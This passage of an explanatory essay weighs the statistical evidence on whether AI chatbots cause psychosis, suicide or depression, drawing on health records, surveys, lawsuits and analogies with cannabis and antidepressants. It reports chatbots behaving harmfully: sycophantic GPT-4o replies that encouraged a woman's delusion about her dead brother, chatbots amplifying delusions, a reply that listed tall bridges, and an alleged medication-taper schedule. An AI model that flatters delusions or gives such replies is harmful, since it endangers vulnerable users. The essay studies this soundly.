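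The loose rate would add 140 cases in the region, for a total of 518, but by Alexander's classification most of the 140 would not be new diagnoses. Of his 60 cases, 19 already had a psychotic illness and 16 never became clearly psychotic. That leaves 25 of 60, which scales to about 58 of the region's 140. If all 140 became new diagnoses, the total would be seven standard deviations above the background, and officials would see the increase in the first year. An increase of 58 is three standard deviations above a known background, but only two if officials compare one year with the year before, so they could easily miss it or dismiss it.

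The same arithmetic applies to doctors' impressions, such as Torous's observation that the expected wave of patients never came. At the strict rate, a psychiatrist who sees 30 patients with new psychosis a year would see about one whom a chatbot had made ill, and would see none in one year out of three. She would also have to ask about chatbots to recognise the case.

A flat count is still good evidence against a large effect, unless some other cause of psychosis declined at the same time. If weekly chatbot use doubled a person's risk of psychosis, and a third of the region's residents used a chatbot weekly, there would be 126 extra cases a year, too many for officials to mistake for chance.

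### Drift in diagnosis and coding

Chance matters much less in a large country:

| | Region of 1.4 million | Country of 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| New cases expected in a year | 378 | 91,800 |
| Standard deviation from chance | 19 | 303 |
| Extra cases at 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 3,400 |
| Extra cases at 1 in 10,000 | 140 | 34,000 |

In a country about the size of the United States, even the strict rate would add 3,400 cases, which is eleven times the standard deviation. But that is an increase of less than 4%, and recorded rates can change that much without any change in people's health.

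Jongsma and colleagues found that the recorded incidence of all psychotic disorders ranged from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study. Part of this variation came from how researchers found their cases. For psychoses other than those that accompany depression or mania, studies that counted people arriving at a relevant service for the first time gave a pooled rate of 17.4, while studies using registers that cover an entire health system gave 90.9. Some of that gap reflects location, since many of the registers are Scandinavian, but a small change in method could still hide a small effect. If a country's records gave the lower rate, and 1% of its population was then switched to a record system that gave the higher one, the national rate would rise from 17.4 to 18.1. That is a 4.2% increase, slightly more than the strict estimate would add.

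Doctors also change which diagnosis they give, the problem Morgenstern raised about trend studies. Kirkbride, Errazuriz and colleagues (2012), in *Incidence of Schizophrenia and Other Psychoses in England, 1950–2009*, found no overall change in the incidence of psychosis, but found reports of a shift away from the diagnosis of schizophrenia. Anyone tracking schizophrenia alone could have mistaken that shift for an improvement in health. Such a shift can hide a real increase, or create a false one if it runs the other way. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger population reduces chance variation but doesn't remove the shift.

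Drift is usually gradual, whereas a new chatbot can reach millions of people within weeks, so a sudden jump of 4% would be stronger evidence of a chatbot effect than the same rise over five years. But people often live with psychotic symptoms for months before they see a doctor, so a sudden rise in cases would be spread across many months of diagnoses.

### Recent suicide figures

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an analysis comparing national psychosis or suicide rates with AI adoption. According to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), American suicides peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, fell through 2024, and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025. Someone could cite these public figures either to defend chatbots or to criticize them.

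The rise of 250 suicides is too small to interpret. *Suicide rises to 10th-leading cause of death in 2024* (Ruder, 2026) gives 48,824 deaths for 2024, so the increase is about half a percent. By chance alone, the difference between two such years has a standard deviation of about 310 deaths. If chatbots had caused or prevented 200 suicides in 2025, the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance in the national total.

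The breakdown by method doesn't point to chatbots either. KFF reports that firearm suicides reached their highest level in 2025 while suicides by other means continued to fall. When an increase is confined to one method, it makes sense to look first at causes connected with that method, such as who owns guns, although a chatbot could also affect a gun owner.

Other things changed over the same years. The United States introduced 988, a short telephone number for people in crisis, in July 2022. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* describes an analysis in which suicide mortality fell most in the states where use of the hotline had grown most, and adds that the hotline may not be the whole explanation. Because that analysis compares states, it is open to the same confounding as a map of chatbot use.

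Gotkine (2026), in *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025*, reports another decline, largest among adolescents and females. This offers limited reassurance about adolescents, one of the groups people worry about most, because the figure is a share of all emergency visits and also falls when more people come in with broken wrists or influenza. If the decline started in 2021, it also began before ChatGPT existed.

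### What health records have found

Health records avoid part of the detection problem because researchers can search them for mentions of chatbots. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, by Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, describes a search of Danish records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. PsyPost reports that ChatGPT supplied the misspellings. The search found 181 matching notes from 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them.

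Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had used a chatbot to fixate on calories, which worsened an eating disorder. The notes also recorded 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

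The 38 patients are 0.07% of the nearly 54,000 in the system, but that is not the risk of harm from a chatbot, because doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots. If even one patient in ten used one between September 2022 and June 2025, there were about 5,400 users, and the notes mention a chatbot for only one in 43 of them. The 38 are also 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot, but that is not the risk either, because a doctor is more likely to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion, such as being a prophet, than that it helped him plan a holiday. The researchers also caution that a patient's condition might have worsened without any chatbot.

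The notes are also a poor measure of how risk changes over time. Aarhus University says that entries describing potentially harmful use clearly increased during the study. More users would produce such an increase even if the risk to each user stayed the same. Greater awareness among staff would too, and the news site DistilINFO reports that the researchers think it explains part of the increase.

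In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues describe a narrower search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They began it after clinicians there noticed more patients with delusions about AI, so Vanderbilt may have had more cases than a typical hospital. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and discarded records that were unrelated to AI or whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters then read the notes. According to a Russian news report, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), 187 of more than 578,000 patient encounters met the criteria, and they involved 73 people.

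The raters judged that 28 of the 73 patients had AI psychosis, meaning that a chatbot had contributed to their symptoms. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their records showed no sign that they had ever talked to a chatbot. Their delusions may be a modern version of delusions about radios and satellites, which people have long had without any broadcast causing them. A researcher who counted every psychotic patient whose records mentioned AI would have reported 73 cases, while the raters found 28.

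Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports the 28 patients as 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt over the period. Many of those people had no psychosis, and an unknown number never used a chatbot, so 0.013% is not the rate among people with psychosis or among chatbot users. The search also left out harms such as the worsened eating disorders in Denmark, where 27 of the 38 patients had a problem other than delusions. The count covers only what clinicians at one hospital wrote about one kind of harm, and the scale the raters used has not been clinically validated.

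In the AI psychosis group, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI and 18% of those with harmless use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Clinicians may also take a fuller history when someone is psychotic for the first time, and so hear more about chatbots. But they would then record more harmless use too, and few of the harmless users were in a first episode. Age is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Лищук reports that the AI psychosis group was significantly younger, and young adults are more likely both to use AI and to have a first episode.

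The raters also classified what the chatbot had done, using four categories that match a scheme which, according to the Harvard Gazette, Torous and two co-authors proposed in *The Lancet*:

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: worsened existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object: became the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst: brought on symptoms in someone who had been well | 3 |
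| Co-author: developed a harmful story together with the user | 1 |

If these proportions are typical, a count of new cases is a poor measure of the harm. Eleven of the 28 patients had been psychotic before, so they would not count as new cases. Most of the others already had symptoms that the chatbot made worse, and many would have received a diagnosis anyway. Only the three catalyst cases clearly add to the count. Incidence doesn't measure severity, so it could stay flat while chatbots made thousands of patients sicker. Some amplified cases would still raise the count, because a chatbot could turn faint symptoms that no doctor would have noticed into an illness that needs treatment. For the rest, readmissions or the length of hospital stays would be better measures.

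According to Psychiatric News, 24 of the 28 patients came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to the model's sycophancy. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so a steady rate would have produced about 16 cases in those months. Far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had heard of AI psychosis, which could also help explain the excess.

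### The dispute over cannabis and schizophrenia

Researchers have argued for decades about a similar mismatch between individual risk and population totals for cannabis and schizophrenia. In 1987, Sven Andréasson and colleagues published a 15-year study of 45,570 Swedish conscripts. Men who had used cannabis more than fifty times before conscription were six times as likely as non-users to develop schizophrenia. A later analysis adjusted for other differences between the men and reduced the figure to about three times.

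Critics asked why schizophrenia had not soared as cannabis became popular if heavy use triples the risk. Louisa Degenhardt, Wayne Hall and Michael Lynskey reported in 2003 that cannabis use had risen steeply in Australia without a matching rise in schizophrenia. The English studies that Kirkbride and colleagues reviewed show no overall rise in psychosis over six decades in which cannabis use went from rare to common.

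Other series showed the opposite. In part of south London, Jane Boydell and colleagues found that the incidence of schizophrenia doubled between 1965 and 1997, and later found that cannabis use among new patients had also increased. But the area's population had changed too. Jongsma and colleagues found a 75% higher risk of psychosis among ethnic minorities, so migration could account for part of the increase in schizophrenia.

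The flat series were weaker evidence against the link than they seemed. Suppose that heavy use triples the risk of schizophrenia, and that the share of heavy users doubles from 2% to 4% of the population. Incidence then rises from 1.04 to 1.08 times what it would be with no heavy users, an increase of 3.8%. A modest change in diagnosis could conceal an increase of that size, which is about what Alexander's strict rate implies for chatbots. The series limited how many cases cannabis could be causing, but they could not show whether it was dangerous to the people who used it most. The conscript study came closer because it recorded each man's cannabis use before he fell ill. Even so, some men may have turned to cannabis because of early symptoms nobody had yet recognised, and some people may turn to chatbots for the same reason.

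In more recent data from Ontario, the trend depends on which diagnosis researchers count. Daniel Myran and colleagues reported in 2025 that the incidence of schizophrenia there stayed stable as Canada loosened its cannabis laws, while the incidence of unspecified psychosis rose from 30 to 55 per 100,000. Cannabis could have caused some of that rise, or doctors could have become slower to diagnose schizophrenia. The same ambiguity would arise with chatbots, since Лищук reports that the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were more likely than the comparison patients to have a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, which a register that counted only schizophrenia would miss.

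## What an average effect says about the people within it

An average effect can hide harm to individuals even when neither chance nor changing diagnoses distort the figures. Suppose that 6% of a population would become severely distressed over a year without chatbots, and 5% would with them. On average, chatbots would reduce severe distress by one percentage point. That could happen if they prevented it in one person in a hundred and harmed nobody, or if they prevented it in six people in a hundred and caused it in five others.

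### Bounds on the share harmed

Everyone in this population would either become distressed or stay well with chatbots, and the same goes for life without them, so there are four kinds of people. The table shows the two extreme ways of dividing 100 people among them:

| | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed either way | 5 | 0 |
| Distressed only with chatbots (harmed) | 0 | 5 |
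| Distressed only without chatbots (helped) | 1 | 6 |
| Well either way | 94 | 89 |

In both columns, five people become distressed with chatbots (the first two rows) and six without them (the first and third rows), so the number helped is always one more than the number harmed. The people harmed are all among the five who become distressed with chatbots, so the share harmed can be from 0% to 5% and the share helped from 1% to 6%.

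In general, if R₁ is the share of people who fare badly with an exposure and R₀ the share who fare badly without it,

max(0, R₁ − R₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(R₁, 1 − R₀)

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these bounds to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues. The reasoning is the same as in Duncan and Davis's bounds for regions. Here the margins of the table are the two rates of distress, and its cells contain the numbers of people harmed and helped.

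A randomised trial does not narrow the range. If researchers randomly assign a million people to use or avoid chatbots, they can show that the rates are 5% and 6% and that chatbots caused the difference. But they see how each participant fares in only one of the two groups. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data reveal the share harmed only in special cases. One is when the outcome never occurs without the exposure. If nobody ever became distressed without using a chatbot, for example, chatbots would have harmed every distressed user.

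Kallus had in mind experiments in which companies show two versions of a product to different users and keep the one with the better average. He argues that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'". He is right, but the upper bound on harm is not a forecast. For chatbots to harm 5% of people in the example, they would have to protect every person who would otherwise have become distressed and make ill another 5% who would have been fine. Anyone who claims that chatbots do large harm despite a favourable average also has to explain the even larger benefit that offsets it.

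Knowing more about the participants can raise the lower bound on the share of people harmed. Suppose that one person in ten is prone to delusions. Among these people, 23% become distressed with chatbots and 15% without them. Among everyone else, the figures are 3% and 5%. The overall rates are still 5% and 6%, but chatbots must be harming at least 8% of the prone group, which is 0.8% of the whole population. The upper bound stays at 5%. A trial that reported only the overall average would show a benefit, without revealing the harm to the prone group.

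### Antidepressants and suicide in the young

Studies of antidepressants in young people have conflicted in this way. Comparisons between places seemed to show that the drugs prevent suicide, while trials showed that they increase suicidal thinking.

*The Relationship Between Antidepressant Prescription Rates and Rate of Early Adolescent Suicide* (Gibbons, Hur and colleagues, 2006) compared prescriptions for SSRIs, a widely used class of antidepressants, with suicides among children aged 5 to 14 in US counties from 1996 to 1998. The suicide rate ranged from as high as 1.7 per 100,000 a year in the counties that prescribed least to as low as 0.7 in those that prescribed most. The paper's statistical model implied that without SSRIs there would have been 253 more child suicides a year, on top of the 311 that occurred.

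The pattern persisted when Gibbons and colleagues adjusted for income and for the number of psychiatrists. Within counties, however, year-to-year changes in prescribing had no significant relation to suicide. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that there were too few deaths to detect one. Lasting differences between counties would also explain why the pattern appeared across counties but not within them. Suicide rates did differ greatly, and were lowest in big cities and highest in thinly populated parts of the West. An earlier study by Mark Olfson and colleagues, which covered ages 10 to 19 and all antidepressants, found the opposite pattern across areas, with more suicides where doctors prescribed more. But in that study, suicide rates tended to fall where prescribing rose during the 1990s. Gibbons and colleagues accept that their data do not allow a direct causal interpretation.

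The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Over 4 to 16 weeks, about 4% of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. By the bounds above, the drug caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour in between 2% and 4% of patients and prevented them in up to 2%.

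Gibbons and colleagues suspected that the difference came from record-keeping, because patients on a drug have side effects, see staff more often, and so have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. The depression questionnaires that every patient completed showed no difference in suicidality. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reply that those questionnaires are poor at detecting it. In one company's trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in young people, 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo had a suicide-related event, yet the questionnaire items on suicide showed no difference. They add that specialists at Columbia University classified the events for the FDA without knowing who had taken the drug. That removes bias in the classification, but not in what patients told staff.

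An average can hide opposite effects, as trials of antidepressants in adults show. According to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*, the FDA reviewed 295 trials with 77,000 adults. Compared with placebo, antidepressants led to five more cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24, made little difference between 25 and 64, and led to six fewer cases per 1,000 people aged 65 and over. In a population with equal numbers of the youngest and oldest adults, the average effect would be slightly favourable, even though the drugs were harming at least five in every 1,000 young adults.

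### The dispute over the warnings

The FDA issued its first advisories in 2003, and in October 2004 it required a boxed warning on all antidepressants. Prescribing to young people then fell, which gave researchers a second way to use population data. If the drugs cause suicide, suicides should fall when prescribing does.

In 2007 Gibbons's group reported the opposite. Youth suicides in the United States had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest annual rise since 1979, and the group predicted 44 more deaths among children under 15 in 2005 than in 2003. Spielmans and colleagues point out that the 2005 figures showed no substantial increase, and that a boxed warning issued in October 2004 can hardly explain a rise over that whole year. Gibbons's group also cited a rise of about half in the Netherlands, but this was an increase from only 34 deaths to 51.

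Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, had a longer series, covering 2000 to 2010, from 11 American health plans. They projected the trends from before the warnings and compared them with what happened in the second year afterwards:

| | Ages 10–17 | Ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant use | −31.0% | −24.3% |
| Poisonings by psychotropic drugs | +21.7% | +33.7% |
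| Suicides | No change | No change |

The researchers used poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts and concluded that the warnings about antidepressants might have backfired. The absolute changes were small. Antidepressant use fell by 0.70 and 1.22 percentage points in the two age groups, and there were about 77 more poisonings among 2.5 million young people.

The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) describes seven critical letters, several of them about the use of psychotropic poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Two of the critics had worked on the study that Lu and colleagues cited to validate this measure. According to Spielmans and colleagues, that study found that psychotropic poisonings capture only about 40% of suicide attempts, and that a third of such poisonings in its American data were not attempts. Lu and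 colleagues had quoted its more favourable Canadian figure. In reply, they accepted that the measure was imperfect but said that hospitals had recorded deliberate self-harm too inconsistently over the years for those records to be used instead.

A crude measure can still track a change if its errors stay constant. But if a third of poisonings are accidents or recreational overdoses, a 65% rise in those alone would produce the whole increase among adolescents. Lu and colleagues also checked poisonings by any drug, with mixed results. Such poisonings rose by 13.9% among adolescents, as one would expect if more of them were attempting suicide, but did not change among young adults, whose psychotropic poisonings had risen most.

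Researchers still disagree about the warnings. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review, found 34 studies of depression and suicide-related outcomes after the warnings, 11 of which met its design standards. In a news release quoted in HealthDay's *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* (2024), Stephen Soumerai, who worked on both the review and the 2014 study, said that the harms were too consistent to be a coincidence and recommended downgrading or perhaps removing the warnings. Spielmans and colleagues think the trials justify the warnings.

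Even if Soumerai is right about the warnings, the drugs could still be unsafe for young people. Lu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which depression diagnoses also fell after the warnings, while neither psychotherapy nor monitoring by doctors increased. Some teenagers may therefore have lost contact with a doctor altogether, which could harm them regardless of the drugs' effects.

### How both findings can be true

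More prescribing could coincide with fewer suicides even if antidepressants make some young people suicidal, because the trials tracked suicidal thoughts and non-fatal behaviour, while the county studies counted deaths. The trials were far too small to measure an effect on deaths. Even at a hundred times the national suicide rate for children, researchers would expect only about one death among 4,400 patients in three months.

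Most of the trials also excluded young people who were actively suicidal, who may have the most to gain from treatment. Trial patients saw clinicians regularly, which could have prevented deaths that would have occurred in ordinary practice. The trials lasted weeks, so they could detect an early reaction to a drug but not the benefit of two years without depression.

Suppose an antidepressant prescribed to 100,000 depressed teenagers brings on suicidal thoughts in 2,000 of them, prevents ten suicides and causes four. A trial would show more suicidal thinking, and national figures would show six fewer deaths. Both would be correct, but neither would show that the drug had caused four suicides.

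Another possible explanation for the favourable pattern across counties is confounding, since places where doctors prescribe more antidepressants may have better psychiatric care. Spielmans and colleagues describe a Swedish study by Dahlberg and Lundin in which higher antidepressant sales predicted fewer suicides, but the association was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for factors such as unemployment and alcohol sales. Among people up to the age of 25, higher sales were associated with more suicides.

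Similarly, even if chatbots really did prevent more suicides than they caused, they could still be giving dangerous replies to a minority of users.

### The attributable fraction

Doctors and courts have to decide whether an exposure harmed a particular person. Suppose that a study with no confounding finds 351 new cases of psychosis a year per million weekly chatbot users and 270 per million non-users. The rate ratio, RR, is 351/270 = 1.3. Epidemiologists use it to calculate the attributable fraction, the share of the users' cases that exceeds what would have occurred without the exposure:

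(RR − 1) / RR = 0.3 / 1.3 = 23%

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in 1988 that the attributable fraction is not the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. It counts only excess cases, of which there are 81 here, and an exposure can cause more cases than the excess. The 23% figure is therefore not the chance that the chatbot caused a given user's psychosis.

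Suppose chatbots also protect 100 people per million, perhaps by persuading them to see a doctor early. They must then cause 181 cases for the total to reach 351. The rate ratio is still 1.3, but chatbots caused 52% of the cases among users. Or suppose chatbots protect nobody, but the 270 people who would have fallen ill anyway did so in March instead of October because they used chatbots. The count for the year is still 351, but chatbots contributed to every case.

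If the study is sound, chatbots caused at least 23% of the cases, but the rates cannot show how much higher the true share is. The 23% is also an average over all 351 people. For a user who only asked for recipes, the probability that a chatbot caused their case may be close to zero.

The difference can decide a lawsuit, because plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. Some American courts have taken this to require a rate ratio above 2, the point at which the attributable fraction passes 50%. A plaintiff with evidence of a rate ratio of 1.3 would fail that test even if chatbots had caused 52% of cases. In the example at the start of this section, where chatbots reduce distress from 6% to 5%, the attributable fraction is −20%, although chatbots could have caused all of the users' distress or none of it.

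### What a transcript adds

Evidence about a particular person can move the probability far from any average. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking a prescription stimulant and had just come through what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit".

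The logs show that she asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself and pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. GPT-4o warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something," and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

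This is direct evidence of sycophancy, which a rate of psychosis could not provide. The logs also show that the woman raised the idea first and the chatbot then encouraged it. They cannot show whether she would have become psychotic that week without the encouragement, since lack of sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis.

Her relapse three months later doesn't settle the question. Doctors sometimes test whether a drug caused a symptom by stopping the drug and seeing whether the symptom returns when the patient resumes it. But by the time she relapsed, she had gone back to ChatGPT and had also stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was also using GPT-5 by then, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If she was right, the relapse didn't require an especially compliant model.

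Pierre and colleagues at least had her medical history. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed 71 news articles about 36 alleged cases. Of the 61 articles with usable information on their evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. Readers of such articles can often judge the chatbot's replies but have little basis for judging what caused the death or breakdown.

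Courts can demand both kinds of record, and they will have many opportunities to do so. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Later in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy who had died earlier in the year, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication and was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. According to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. No court had tested the allegation that the taper contributed to her death when EconoTimes reported the case on 28 October in *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy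 Drug* (2026).

A rate ratio for chatbot users would help little here because the alleged route to harm is so specific. Stopping an anti-seizure drug can bring seizures back, and medical evidence may show whether one killed her. The transcript could confirm that ChatGPT supplied the schedule, and her earlier messages might show whether she had already decided to stop. If she had, the court would still need to know what she would have done without the chatbot. She might have asked a neurologist, who could have talked her out of it, or she might have stopped all at once. Her messages can at most hint at which, because she never had to make that choice. Even if the cause of her death remained uncertain, the transcript could be enough to judge whether ChatGPT should have given her a schedule at all.

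## From chatbot use to chatbot behaviour

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote to one person. Surveys of individuals cover thousands of people and avoid the errors that come from grouping people together, but most record only how often someone uses AI. If such a survey finds more distress among heavy users, sycophancy is one of at least five possible explanations.

### Two surveys of individuals

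Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 adults from all 50 states in April and May 2025, recruiting them online rather than by random sampling. Respondents reported how often they used generative AI and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. About one in ten used AI at least daily. After adjustment for sociodemographic differences, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Using AI at least daily was associated with 29% greater odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 15% to 46%).

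One point out of 27 is a small difference for any one person. Among people who use AI every day, the survey found no sign that heavier use goes with more symptoms, although the two estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. The difference was largest among people aged 45 to 64, at 1.38 points, and nearly as large among those aged 25 to 44, at 1.22. Harvard Kennedy School's *How is AI use connected with depression?* reports that daily users aged 45 to 64 had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Frequent use was more common among younger adults, so the link was not strongest at the ages when people use AI most.

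Personal use was associated with depression scores 0.31 points higher, and 87% of daily users reported personal use. This association is consistent with harm from sycophancy, because a chatbot has more opportunity to flatter someone who describes a quarrel than someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula. But people who are lonely or out of work also have more reason to take personal troubles to a chatbot, and they would be more depressed whatever it replied.

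A second survey looked at psychosis. Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, questioned Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analysed 952 of them. They used a screening questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as hearing things that others do not, and the distress these cause. A high score doesn't mean that someone is becoming psychotic, only that a clinician is more likely to find a real risk. Among the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored above the cutoff:

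| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| Regards an AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Agrees that AI supplies facts about others' plans to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 |

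People who had never used AI had about the same average score as people who had, so a comparison of users with non-users would have shown little difference. Scores differed only by how often people used AI and what they used it for. Of the four motives Buck and Maheux measured, emotional support correlated most strongly with risk, at 0.33, and learning most weakly, at 0.14.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring a chatbot's behaviour, but it records respondents' beliefs about the replies. A person who already suspects her neighbours may read confirmation into a careful answer. She would also score highly on both questionnaires simply because both ask about suspicion, an overlap that Buck and Maheux acknowledge. They say their data cannot show whether AI use affects symptoms, symptoms affect AI use, or something else affects both.

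### Five explanations for the same link

Each explanation for a link between use and distress makes at least one prediction that the others do not:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies mislead users | Among people with equal hours of use and equally accurate answers, those whose chatbot agrees with them more fare worse |
| Distressed people seek out chatbots | Distress comes first, and relieving it reduces chatbot use |
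| Use displaces sleep or company | Harm depends on the hours lost, whatever the chatbot writes, and protecting those hours prevents it |
| Replies are wrong without being flattering | Harm follows particular errors, even when the chatbot contradicts the user |
| A third factor drives both | Removing that factor reduces both use and distress, but changing either one alone leaves the other as it was |

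Distress could easily produce a link as strong as the one in the depression survey. If 10% of people without depression used AI daily, and 12.5% of people with depression did, the odds ratio would be

(0.125 / 0.875) / (0.100 / 0.900) = 1.29

even if AI had never affected anyone's mood. Dohnány and colleagues give a reason to expect such a difference: people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which inclines them to longer and more frequent conversations with chatbots. Heavy use can even be a symptom. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist quoted by López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, has a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks that the showers cause the mania.

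A third factor could be the loss of a job, which gives someone more free time to use a chatbot and a reason to be depressed. In that case, persuading them to stop using the chatbot would not relieve their depression, and they would still have the free time if their depression were treated, but a new job might help with both.

Errors that involve no flattery are easy to overlook because, like flattery, they come from the model. Examples include the reply that listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost a job, and a wrong dose given in a neutral tone. Retraining a model to disagree more would not prevent either error.

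Researchers could narrow the possible explanations by randomly assigning some people to give up AI. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Perlis and colleagues cite two trials in which abstaining from social media helped some people very modestly, and they consider a similar approach for AI. If mood improved more among those who gave up AI, prior distress and third factors could not explain the difference, because the groups were chosen by chance. But those participants would have given up the flattery, the errors and the late nights all at once, so researchers would learn that use had been harmful but not which part of it to change.

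### "AI use" as a mixture

Even that effect would not be a fixed quantity, because "AI use" covers many models and purposes. Suppose that 80% of users ask only for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, which has no effect on their mood. Another 15% rehearse difficult conversations, which lowers their risk of severe distress by 2 points. The remaining 5% confide every night in a sycophantic model, which raises their risk by 8 points. The average effect of use is

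0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × (−2) + 0.05 × 8 = +0.1 points

If the share who confide every night rises to 10% and the recipe group shrinks by the same amount, the average becomes +0.5. The harm from using AI appears to have increased fivefold, although no model has changed. If the shares stay the same but the developer makes the model harmless to those who confide in it, the average falls to −0.3. A survey that found +0.1 would accurately describe that year's mix of users and models, but it would be a poor guide to how any one of those models behaves.

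Chatbots differ widely in how they respond to vulnerable users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, while another scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. The simulated user and the judge were also Claude models, which might have biased the scores in Sonnet 4.5's favour, but it still scored only 1.9 when an OpenAI model filled both roles. A survey respondent who reports daily AI use could have been using any of these chatbots. A single product can also change during a survey. In late April 2025, while the depression survey was under way, OpenAI released and then withdrew an unusually sycophantic update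 to GPT-4o.

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying one kind of product. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot sold as a friend or partner. The study identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. Matched comparison groups wrote about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or no AI at all. After their first forum post, Replika users wrote more about grief and about other people, and also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

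Following the same people over time largely cancels out lasting differences between Replika users and others, but not the effect of something that happened at about the time they joined. A woman might download Replika because her husband has died, and then write about grief and loneliness for a year. The increase in grief-related language makes that explanation hard to dismiss. People may also use Replika for months before they first post in a forum. And if Replika did make people lonelier, the cause could be its sycophancy or the evenings they spent using it.

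### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questions the team registered in advance: whether voice and type of conversation would affect loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

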